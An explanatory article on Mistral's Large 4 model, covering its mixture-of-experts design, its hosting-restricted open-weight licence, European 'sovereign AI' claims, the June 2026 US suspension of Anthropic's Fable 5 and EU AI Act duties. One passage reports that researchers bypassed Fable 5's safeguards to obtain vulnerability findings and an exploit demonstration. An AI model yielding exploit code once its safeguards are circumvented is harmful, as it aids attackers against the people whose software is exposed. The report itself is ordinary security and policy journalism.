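# Mistral Large 4 and the case for European AI sovereignty

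## What are Mistral Large 4 and "sovereign AI"?

Mistral Large 4 is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, from the French company Mistral AI. Mistral gave developers access to it over the internet on 6 October 2026 and released the model for anyone to download on 29 October. It has about one trillion parameters, more than any earlier Mistral model. The company presents it as a foundation for "sovereign AI", roughly meaning AI that a government or business can keep using regardless of what a foreign company or government decides. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to AI they don't control.

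Mistral is based in Paris and was founded in April 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Mistral AI*. Arthur Mensch is chief executive, Guillaume Lample is chief scientist and Timothée Lacroix is chief technology officer. The company says its science team has grown from three people to roughly 300. It sells models, software and computing capacity, and names finance, manufacturing, defence, energy and the public sector as its main markets.

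The model is also nicknamed "Le Chonk", after internet slang for a very fat cat. In June 2026 people on Reddit and X invented a giant Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat", with fake test results and, in some versions, more than 30 trillion parameters, and Mensch joined in. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral's executives chose the nickname as a nod to the people who had hoped for a model that big.

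### Weights, tokens and experts

A language model generates text through a long calculation. It splits the existing text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then multiplies and adds those numbers in successive layers to calculate a score for every token that might come next. Finally, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

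The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that the program multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them in tiny steps until the model predicts real text well. Running the model requires the finished weights and big enough machines, so anyone without both has to rely on someone who has them.

Companies also bill by the token. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens sent to Large 4 and $2.10 per million that the model writes. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 75,000-word book is about 100,000 tokens and costs seven cents to feed to the model. Large 4's context window, the most it can take in at once, is one million tokens, or about ten such books. The model accepts images as well as text, using a separate component of 1.6 billion parameters to convert images into numbers that the rest of the model can use. The model produces only text, including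 computer code.

Large 4 uses a mixture-of-experts design, which makes it faster and cheaper to run than if every token had to pass through all of its trillion parameters. Parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called experts. A small component, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. Large 4 uses 4 of 128 experts for each token, plus one shared expert that handles every token, as Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. The word "expert" is slightly misleading, because nobody assigns one block to law and another to chemistry. Any division of labour arises during training.

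Mistral puts the total at 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, a little under 5%, are active for any one token. If the experts are all the same size, then by rough arithmetic the 128 that the router chooses among hold about 1,030 billion parameters, and each token uses about 32 billion of those. The other 17 billion or so active parameters are used for every token.

Some accounts give 52 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. Both figures are right. According to Maier, only the higher one includes the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers at the start, and the output layer, which turns numbers back into token scores at the end. The router chooses which parameters to use afresh for each token, so a long task draws on far more of the model than either figure, and press reports that give 49 or 52 billion "for each task" are slightly wrong. This is also why all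 trillion parameters normally have to sit in memory, even though each step uses only a few of them, so the design saves computation but does very little to reduce the size of the machine needed.

Large 4 replaces Mistral Large 3, which has the same kind of design. Mistral (2025) gives the older model's specifications in its documentation.

| | Large 3 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 2 December 2025 | Preview 6 October 2026, weights 29 October 2026 |
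| Total parameters | 675 billion | about 1.05 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 41 billion | 49 billion |
| Active share | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Context window | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |

Large 4's total parameter count is more than half again as large as its predecessor's, but its active parameter count is only a fifth larger. It can therefore store much more while doing modestly more arithmetic for each token.

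### Open-weight and closed models

A closed model is one whose maker does not release the weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are closed, so customers can use them only by sending text to machines run by the maker or one of its partners and getting an answer back. Customers usually do this through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another.

The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights as files. A bank or a ministry can copy them onto machines it owns or rents (self-hosting) and train them further on its own documents. It can also buy access to the model from a company that hosts it, which is called Model as a Service. "Open-weight" means less than "open source", because the weights may come without the data or code that produced them, and they come with a licence. Large 4's licence puts a condition on companies that want to sell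 access to the model.

On 6 October, Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 through its API only. It promised the weights for the "end of this month", and *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the date as 27 October. Mistral wanted the weeks in between for more training and for testing with software developers, cybersecurity firms and government agencies. When the French site Le Recul checked Mistral's documentation on 9 October, the entries for the model's weights and licence both read "Coming soon", while the launch announcement used the term "open-weight" six times (Le Recul, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026). For the three weeks between the preview and the planned release of the weights, customers of Large 4 depended on Mistral just as customers of a closed model depend on its maker.

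The weights appeared on 29 October, two days after the date given in the press, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They differed from the weights behind the original preview because Mistral had spent the three weeks in between on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This changes the values of the parameters but not their number. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a rise from 28% to 41% on one coding test. Scores from early October are therefore for a weaker model than the one people can download.

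Mistral also gave users more control over how long the model reasons before it answers, as early testers had asked. The released version has low, medium and high settings. Longer reasoning uses more tokens, so it costs more.

### What "sovereign" means

"Sovereign AI" has no equally exact meaning. Mistral says in the post accompanying the weights that it is "defining the sovereign AI category", but it sells the product, so an independent definition is preferable. In the strict sense, sovereign AI is AI that a state or an organisation can keep using and controlling without a foreign party's consent. Vendors often use the term more loosely and may apply it to any service that runs in a local data centre. Mistral asks for more than that, at least in principle. It writes that control over where AI runs is "only one part of AI sovereignty", and that customers also need control over the models.

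The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) is the closest thing to an official European yardstick for sovereign AI. It sets out how the Commission judges the sovereignty of cloud services, meaning computing that customers rent over the internet. The framework doesn't define sovereign AI, but it includes data and AI among its concerns, and an AI model that a company hosts for others is a cloud service. arc42's *EU CSF*, a summary from a software-architecture project, reduces the assessment to who controls a service, which jurisdictions affect it and what it needs from outside.

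The Commission's method produces two results. One is a level from 0 to 4, the Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL. InfoQ (2025) glosses SEAL-0 as no sovereignty at all. In guidance from June 2026, the European Commission (2026) describes SEAL-2 as data sovereignty, SEAL-3 as technological autonomy and SEAL-4 as full sovereignty. The public body that is buying the service decides the minimum level it will accept. The other result is an overall score, which assessors build up from 48 criteria in eight categories:

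- strategic
- legal and jurisdictional
- data and AI
- operational
- supply chain
- technological
- security and compliance
- environmental sustainability

Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *Cloud providers see EU Commission set out its approach to ‘cloud sovereignty’* that the framework covers only the Commission's own purchases, though it might foreshadow the definition in the Cloud and AI Development Act, an EU law then in preparation.

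Still, the framework has two features worth keeping. It treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, and it rates a service as a whole, with its owner, its staff and its suppliers. A file of weights has no SEAL level. The same copy of Large 4 could sit inside a service that scores well and inside another that scores badly, depending on who runs the machines and under which law. So "is Large 4 sovereign?" is not quite a well-formed question. It needs a particular customer and a particular way of running the model, and even then the word covers several separate worries:

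1. Can someone switch the model off?
2. Whose law reaches the data?
3. Who made the model?
4. Who supplies the hardware?
5. Is the model good enough?

Customers can lose access to a model for ordinary reasons as well as political ones. A government might order a company to cut off foreign customers, but a company can also go bankrupt, raise its prices beyond what customers can afford, block a type of request or retire an old product. Mistral's documentation lists Large 3 as deprecated from 31 October 2026 and directs developers to Large 4 for new work. A customer who has built and carefully tested a system around one model may not want to switch on the supplier's timetable.

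Which laws apply to the data is a separate question from reliability, because a reliable service can still expose what its users type into it. A hospital that sends patient records to a hosted model has to know where the machines are and which company operates them, since a company may have to obey the courts of its home country even when its machines are elsewhere. Mistral lets customers choose the region where it processes their data, but limited transfers to subcontractors may take place outside that region.

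Another part of sovereignty is provenance, meaning who trained the model, where, on what data and from which earlier models. A buyer can't tell what a model learned in training by reading its trillion numbers, so trusting the model partly means trusting its maker. Mistral advertises Large 4's "clear lineage from inception to release". Provenance also matters for the future, because a downloaded model stays the same while newer ones overtake it, and a customer who wants a successor depends on someone being willing to train and publish one.

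Open weights do least to reduce dependence on hardware suppliers. Running the model requires specialised chips, and their supply depends on the companies that make them and those companies' governments. Mistral trained Large 4 on chips from the American company Nvidia. An organisation that already has chips can keep running them for years, but it needs a willing supplier to replace them or add more.

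A firm can address one of these worries and still face another. A French firm that uses an American closed model in a Frankfurt data centre keeps its data in Europe, but it cannot keep the model running if the provider withdraws it. If the same firm ran Chinese weights on its own servers, no provider could cut it off, but the model's behaviour would depend on how a developer in China had trained it.

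Whether the model is good enough is the only one of these questions that isn't about control. None of the Commission's eight categories measures how well a service does its job. AI buyers have to judge that separately, because the gap between an ordinary model and a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability available at the time) can determine whether a task gets done. How much capability is enough depends on the work. A town hall that wants summaries of letters can use a model well behind the leaders. A team that looks for flaws in its own software before attackers find them may need a better one, since the attackers are free to use the best model they can get.

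## What danger does Mistral say it protects customers from?

Mistral's main promise about Large 4 is that nobody can take the model away from a customer who has a copy. In its launch post of 6 October, under the heading "Forged in Europe. Built for AI sovereignty", Mistral wrote that it wanted to give customers "control over their AI". When it published the weights on 29 October, it promised them the power to "own, customize, and control" the model. Nolan reports that Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, said "business continuity" is the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare, who worry that access to closed models "can be cut off". Stock argued that nobody can cut off access to a model once its weights are public.

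Mensch was making the same case before Large 4 existed. At London Tech Week in 2025 he warned about American firms "having the keys" to their models and said of the off switch that "you don't want to leave it to another country", as The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* (2026) recalls. He also accuses some closed providers of using what they learn from customers to compete with them, a warning that, as Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, points out, leads straight to Mistral's own products. The launch post adds a worry about closed models that refuse legitimate security work. But the fear of being cut off is the core of the pitch, and it rests on a short argument:

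1. The provider of a closed model can withdraw it, limit who may use it or change how it behaves, and a government can force the provider to do so.
2. Customers build and test their systems around one version of a model, so losing that version is expensive.
3. Nobody can withdraw a copy of the weights that a customer has already downloaded.
4. So a customer who holds the weights no longer risks losing the model.

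None of these steps is unreasonable, but the argument leaves out how often providers withdraw models and how much that harms customers. A buyer needs to know both before giving up a better model for one that is less likely to be withdrawn.

### The shutdown of June 2026

On 28 October, the day before Mistral released the weights, a German trade magazine published *KI-Abschaltung entlarvt Europas digitale Verwundbarkeit* ("AI shutdown exposes Europe's digital vulnerability"). The article is about an event from four months earlier, when Anthropic had to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

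Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released both on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used national security export controls.

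The export rule also cut off Americans in the United States, and the law firm Steptoe explains why. Under US rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export", and needs a licence just as a shipment abroad would. To keep serving only Americans, Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality. It could not reliably check this in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates on which access changed.

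| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General release | Small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody | Some US organisations, once the government had approved them |
| From 1 July | Users worldwide, on Anthropic's own services | Restored, with talks continuing about wider partner access |

The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days for people who used it directly through Anthropic. Those who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. GovConWire reported that work to restore the model on those companies' clouds was still under way after the relaunch.

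The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a product. It tested a range of less capable models, including some of its own older ones, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. It still complied on the evening the order arrived. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added that the department could reimpose them.

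This clearly demonstrates the first step in Mistral's argument. The provider did not want to withdraw the models and said so publicly. Its customers had done nothing wrong, yet they lost access without warning.

The Fable 5 order is much weaker evidence that losing a model is expensive for customers. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so hardly anyone can have built and tested an important system around it. Anthropic's other models kept working, and companies that had switched to Fable 5 could go back to whatever they had used before. An order against a year-old model that banks and hospitals relied on would do far more damage. Steptoe's account of the rules doesn't limit them to new models, but no such order has been issued yet.

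The order didn't single out Europeans either. American customers lost Fable 5 at the same time as European ones. Nationality made a difference only near the end, when US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

European politicians nevertheless reached the conclusion Mistral had been arguing for. On 21 June, while the models were still off, Frischholz wrote in *3 Erkenntnisse* that Washington had established a "kill switch" for AI, and some European lawmakers used the same phrase. The European Commission called the episode a further illustration of why Europe needs more technological sovereignty. Mistral's new marketing chief, Brian Hall, thanked "Anthropic and the US government" for showing why the company was in such an interesting position. But EU leaders had no intention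 of challenging Donald Trump over the order when they met him at the G7 summit that week, according to a Politico report that The Next Web cites.

### Delays, retirements, changes and outages

Governments can also keep customers from getting a model in the first place. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them, while OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

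OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, unlike Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026), but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become the long-term default (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). On 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, OpenAI released the model to everyone with the government's approval (The Next Web, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off*, 2026).

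Most customers in this episode had to wait two weeks for a better model that about 20 companies got early, but nobody lost a working system. Holding the weights of Large 4, or of any other model, would not have shortened the wait, because customers were waiting for a model they had never had.

Delays like this also look more likely to recur than sudden recalls do. A 2 June executive order set up a voluntary process in which companies give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* treats the episode as a template and notes that the same framework covers OpenAI's American rivals.

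Mistral also gives different customers different levels of access. During the October preview, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities could use a version of Large 4 with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities, while the public got the ordinary version. Anthropic had voluntarily made a similar split when it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners.

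Downloaded weights help most with a more ordinary danger, the routine retirement of a model. Mistral deprecated Large 3 just under eleven months after releasing it. Deprecation is a maker's notice that customers should stop building on a product, and it often comes before a shutdown. Developers could try the preview of Large 4 from 6 October, but the finished version arrived only two days before the deprecation date, which is very little time for a bank that needs months to validate a new model. But Large 3 is an open-weight model, so a bank with its own copy can ignore the date and keep running the version it has tested. A customer of a closed model has to move whenever the provider turns the old one off.

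A provider can also change a model without changing its name. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic had added a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. In over 99% of cases, it blocks the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mistral made a smaller change between the preview and the release of Large 4, replacing the setting that turned reasoning off with the new "low" mode. People who run their own copy of a model decide when to take such changes.

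Finally, ownership shifts responsibility for outages from the provider to the customer. Customers of a hosted model usually rely on a service-level agreement, in which the provider commits to keeping the service running for a stated share of the time. Mistral sells one as part of a "Priority Tier" for critical work. A customer that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't depend on anyone else's uptime, but its own staff have to fix whatever breaks. A small firm with a single cluster may well be offline more often than a large provider.

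### What a closed provider can offer

Providers of closed models can address some of these worries with ordinary contract terms, such as a long notice period before a planned retirement or the right to stay on a fixed version for a year. But a contract can't authorise a provider to break the law. In June, Anthropic gave its customers no notice because it had received none itself.

European data centres would not have helped either. The June order applied based on the user's nationality, so a French employee counted as a foreign national whether the request went to a server in Virginia or Frankfurt.

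The providers' better answer is that they are trying to make such orders rarer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Anthropic has since promised officials earlier access to its most capable models so that they can test the safeguards before a broad release. If this works, officials will raise any objections before customers depend on a model. Customers would wait longer for new models, as OpenAI's did, but that is a good trade for anyone who cares mainly about continuity.

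Customers can also protect themselves without owning anything. In June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find all software that might call the suspended models, reroute it, and record which substitute they used. A firm that has done this work in advance can change models quickly. But the obvious substitutes for an American closed model are other American closed models, and the US government has power over all of them. An order against one company leaves plenty of alternatives, but a broad restriction on foreign access might leave a European firm with none. This seems to me the best reason for a firm to keep a downloaded model ready, even if it prefers to use something else day to day.

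Using the downloaded model for everything is harder to justify on these grounds. The Fable 5 suspension lasted about 5% of a year, and a customer who never uses the best closed models, to avoid a similar interruption, also goes without them for the other 95%. Mensch conceded in June that "we do not yet own the best language models". But nobody knew on 12 June that the suspension would last 19 days, and an organisation that can't tolerate an interruption of unknown length, such as a hospital or an air traffic controller, has to plan for a permanent one.

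### What a downloaded copy leaves out

Only customers who hold the weights and have machines to run them on get this protection. Someone who uses Large 4 through Mistral's API is as dependent on Mistral as a closed model's customer is on its maker. Mistral does offer API customers a European deployment that it says it runs end to end, under European law and independently of other digital service providers. This would make it harder for the US government to interrupt the service. But customers would then depend on a French company instead of an American one, which may be acceptable to a French ministry but not to a Brazilian bank.

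The claim that nobody can withdraw the model is essentially right for customers who hold a copy. The licence sets some limits on its use, and a government could make using it illegal on its own territory, but neither Mistral nor a foreign government can delete a file from a machine it doesn't control. However, a downloaded copy doesn't update itself. A customer who had somehow frozen the October preview would have missed everything that Large 4 gained from three more weeks of training. Anthropic could add its new safety classifier to Fable 5 for every user at once, whereas Mistral can only publish a corrected version of Large 4 and hope that people install it.

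The weights don't come with support either. An organisation that runs a trillion-parameter model needs people who can keep it working, and if it buys that help from Mistral, it still depends on Mistral for part of the service. If Mistral failed, the organisation would still have the weights, but the engineers who know them best would leave for other jobs.

Mistral has published the weights of Large 4, but it doesn't have to publish those of later models. Stock unintentionally illustrated this problem when he warned customers that Chinese open models might fall under export controls. By his own reasoning, such controls could not affect copies people already have, so the warning only makes sense for later versions. It applies to French models too. Mistral could keep its next model closed, or a European government could restrict its export. Customers would then be left with Large 4, which would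 still run as before.

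## What does the licence allow?

Large 4's licence lets most organisations do almost anything with the model except sell access to it. Mistral calls it the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License and adapted it from the MIT licence, which dates from the 1980s and lets people use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Mistral's version adds a condition that gives Mistral a say over which other companies may host the model.

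### The terms

The German site KIberblick goes through the text in *Mistral Large 4: offen, europäisch, nicht vorn* ("open, European, not in front", 2026). The main terms are:

1. Anyone may use the model, change it, train it further and pass it on, for commercial purposes or otherwise.
2. Anyone who passes on the weights has to include the licence notice.
3. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, itself or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use.
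4. A company is in that business if third parties reach the model through its API or hosted endpoint (an address to which programs send requests) and have meaningful control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data.
5. Two activities don't count as Model as a Service. One is selling a product that has the model built into particular functions, and the other is forwarding requests to a model that someone else runs.

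The third term applies to the whole company, not just its hosting. Suppose one subsidiary of a telecoms group sells access to Large 4, and another wants to build the model into an app for paying phone bills. The second subsidiary needs a licence because its sister company sells access, although an unconnected company could build the same app without one. According to KIberblick, purely internal use is free in any case.

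### A ministry, a software firm and a cloud company

A ministry that runs Large 4 on its own servers for its own staff needs nothing from Mistral. It can train the model on its files, keep the result secret and give a copy to another ministry with the notice attached. It can probably use rented servers too, because a cloud company that supplies only the servers isn't giving anyone access to the model.

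It is less clear whether the licence allows one public body to run the model for others. A central government IT agency might host Large 4 and let twenty ministries send it whatever they like. If those ministries are legally separate from the agency, they look like third parties with control over the inputs. The agency could reasonably argue that it isn't a business and that its use isn't commercial, but it should get Mistral's answer in writing before spending millions on hardware.

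A software firm can also use Large 4 freely as long as the model stays inside the product. For example, a firm needs no licence for an accounting program with a button that summarises an invoice, because the firm writes the instructions to the model and the customer supplies only the invoice. If the firm instead gives customers a key that lets their own programs send any text to Large 4, it is selling access and needs a licence.

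Many products fall between these two. The same accounting program might have a chat box where customers can type whatever they want, while the firm adds hidden instructions that keep the model on the subject of accounting. It is unclear whether those customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", since they write the questions but the firm decides what surrounds them. One could also argue that the chat box is just another function with the model built in, which would put it outside the condition. A coding assistant is even harder to classify, because a useful one has to accept almost any instruction. The licence doesn't define "meaningful control", and KIberblick advises firms building products like these to ask Mistral first.

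A firm could avoid the problem by delivering the weights with its software, so that each customer runs the model on its own machines. But this only works for customers with very large servers.

A European cloud company that wants to sell access to Large 4 needs Mistral's permission, regardless of the company's size or where its machines are.

### Why hosting rights matter for sovereignty

Most organisations will never run a trillion-parameter model like Large 4 themselves. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and KIberblick concludes that most teams would need a data centre or a hosting company to run it. These organisations get the benefits of open weights only if they can choose among hosts and switch between them, but Mistral decides which hosts are available for Large 4.

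Besides Mistral's own API, KIberblick lists three places to get the model, all run by American companies: OpenRouter, an Nvidia endpoint and Microsoft Foundry. OpenRouter mainly forwards requests to other companies' machines, which the licence allows, while Nvidia and Microsoft presumably have agreements with Mistral. So a European customer may be able to buy Large 4 from Microsoft but not from the local cloud provider it would rather trust with its data. Mistral may well grant licences to European hosts on generous terms, but they have to ask a competitor, because Mistral sells hosted access too.

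The condition also leaves customers less protected when Mistral retires a model. Mistral has deprecated Large 3, but any cloud company may keep selling access to it because its licence, Apache 2.0, has no hosting condition. When Mistral retires Large 4, organisations without their own machines can keep using it only if a host with Mistral's permission still offers it.

Ownership matters for the same reason, because an American company that bought Mistral would presumably take over the right to approve or refuse hosts. The French government screens foreign takeovers and might block the sale, but a Polish host has no say in that, and Mistral is already a foreign company to it. So Large 4 is sovereign in the strict sense for a Polish ministry with its own servers, but not for a Polish cloud company.

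The condition is understandable, because training a model is expensive and a host that did not pay for the training could charge less than Mistral. Maier calls the restriction "a reasonable business choice", and customers who want a Large 5 need Mistral to earn money from Large 4. But Mistral does not need a permanent veto over hosts to protect that income. Some software companies use the Business Source License, which restricts commercial use at first and becomes an open-source licence within four years. Mistral could promise something similar for Large 4 and lose little, since few people will pay much for a model that old. Without such a promise, a large public buyer could ask for a contract that gives a named second host the right to take over if Mistral stops offering the model.

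### How other licences compare

Mistral has changed its licensing policy several times. Mistral's *Model weights*, a documentation page on older models, lists Mistral 7B and many other small models under Apache 2.0, which it describes as permitting use "without any constraints". An earlier Mistral Large came under a research licence, and the page directs companies that want to use such models commercially to Mistral's sales team. Mistral put Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. Mistral Medium 3.5 has a "Modified MIT license", according to a model card archived in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Large 4's terms are therefore stricter than Large 3's and much looser than the earlier Large's.

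The main Chinese alternatives are Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek's models of the same name. In 2025, Z.ai released GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek released R1, both under the plain MIT licence.

| Model | Licence | May a host sell access without asking? | Conditions on ordinary products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Keep the licence and notices with copies |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | No, whatever its size | Keep the licence notice with copies |
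| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own terms | Only if its group revenue is under $20 million | Very large products must credit the model on screen |
| GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Yes | Keep the licence notice with copies |

The Chinese Kimi K3's licence gives a small European host more freedom than the European Large 4's. A start-up with revenue of $5 million can sell access to Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot, but it has to ask Mistral before selling access to Large 4. A big telecoms company has to negotiate in both cases.

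GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the newest models in their families, are closer rivals to Large 4. If their makers have kept the MIT terms, any European host can sell them freely. A host should still read the licence file of the exact version it plans to offer, since other developers besides Mistral also vary their terms. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, surveyed the main open-weight families in September 2026 and found that no two have the same licensing.

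Mistral's model list includes Z.ai's GLM-5.2, as rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds* points out. If Mistral serves that model to customers without a special agreement with Z.ai, it is using a permission that it doesn't give to companies hosting Large 4.

The hosting condition also means that Large 4 is not open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, doesn't accept licences that restrict use in a particular line of business. Apache 2.0 meets that definition, but critics argue that even Large 3 fell short of open source because Mistral withheld so much else. The European Open Source AI Index, an academic database, found no training code for Large 3 or information about its training data. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the index on the day Large 3 came out, accused Mistral of "open-washing", or passing off open weights as open source. Mistral describes Large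 4 more carefully, calling it "fully open-weight" in its release post.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The difference between open-weight and open-source has legal consequences in Europe. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, and Article 53 gives their providers four main duties:

1. write technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request
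2. give companies that build on the model the information they need
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
4. publish a summary of the content used for training

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The lawmakers reasoned that anyone who publishes all this has already been fairly transparent. But the weights reveal little about copyright or training data, so the other two duties still apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that "all providers" of general-purpose models must publish the training summary.

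Large 4 almost certainly doesn't qualify for the exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence is disqualified if it requires users to get a separate commercial licence for specific uses, as Mistral's does for hosting. The guidelines also rule out restrictions based on the number of users, which suggests that Moonshot's revenue threshold would fail too. Large 3's Apache licence has neither kind of restriction.

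Even a fully open licence might not have qualified Large 4 for the exemption, which doesn't cover models with systemic risk. These are models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, for example by making large cyberattacks easier. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which could perform that many operations in a month or two, so the model probably exceeds that threshold. A provider can contest the presumption, but it has to give the Commission evidence that its model poses no such risk.

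The Act doesn't exempt open models with systemic risk, because openness doesn't make a dangerous capability less dangerous. People can inspect an open-weight model more easily than a closed one, but they can also remove its safeguards, and the maker can't recall it. The provider therefore has the same duties as the provider of a closed model with systemic risk. It has to test the model, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft makes little sense once the weights are public, but the duty still applies before release.

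Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The final version, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* applies the copyright chapter to every general-purpose model, but the safety and security chapter only to models with systemic risk. Mistral signed the Code in July 2025, according to Europe Alternatives, a directory of European software.

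Mistral classes Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" on its legal site and offers compliance documents to download. For Ministral 3 8B, a much smaller model, it has published a *Public Summary of Training Content* that follows the Commission's template. In the field for earlier models that the new one depends on, Mistral listed its own Mistral Small 3.1. The Act requires a summary for Large 4 too, which would let customers compare the entry in that field with Mistral's claim of a "clear lineage".

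But customers can't use these summaries to check every training document, because the template covers broad categories of data and the most heavily used websites. According to the European Commission's explanatory notice, the aim is to increase transparency and help rightsholders, among others, to enforce their rights. Liesenfeld wants more than this, arguing that proper compliance testing is impossible without documented data.

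Large 4 probably falls outside the exemption, which is good for customers. Mistral then has to tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, which it could have withheld under a fully open licence. The duties also stay with Mistral in nearly all cases. Under the Commission's guidelines, an organisation that retrains someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training did. A ministry that adapts Large 4 to its own files will use far less than that.

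## What does it take to train and run, and what comes from outside Europe?

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Running the finished model takes eight. These GPUs come mainly from the American company Nvidia. Because running Large 4 takes so few of them, an organisation that only wants to run the model depends far less on future American deliveries than Mistral does.

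### Two months on 3,800 chips

Mistral says it trained the model "from scratch", without starting from someone else's weights. It used its own European data centres and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which combine Blackwell GPUs with a conventional processor called Grace. Mistral then used the same machines to run the October preview. Franzen reports that training took roughly two months on 4,000 GPUs, a figure presumably rounded up from 3,800. According to Stanciuc, training used about 10 megawatts of power.

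Drawing ten megawatts for 60 days uses 14.4 million kilowatt-hours. At an assumed €0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost about €1.4 million, a small fraction of the price of several thousand GPUs.

The usual measure of a training run is its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. The public figures allow a rough estimate:

total operations = GPUs × operations per second per GPU × seconds × utilisation

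Nvidia rates these GPUs at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second for 16-bit calculations. Sixty days is 5.2 million seconds. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips reach. For a large run, 30% to 40% is a reasonable guess, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The total is roughly 1.5 to 2 × 10^25 operations.

The estimate could be too high or too low. At 20% utilisation, the total would be about 10^25, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. But Mistral distributes the main version of Large 4 in an 8-bit format. If it also did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips can do twice as fast, the total could be higher than estimated. The estimate also excludes the later reinforcement learning.

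The amount of training text the estimate implies offers a way to check it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token the model learns from, so Large 4 needs about 3 × 10^11 operations per token. Dividing the estimate by that number gives 50 to 67 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a large Chinese model from 2025, on about 36 trillion, and training Large 4 on the same amount would take just over 10^25 operations. So the lower end of the estimate looks more likely, or even something slightly below it. A detailed technical report could settle the matter, but KIberblick wrote on 30 October that it was still to come.

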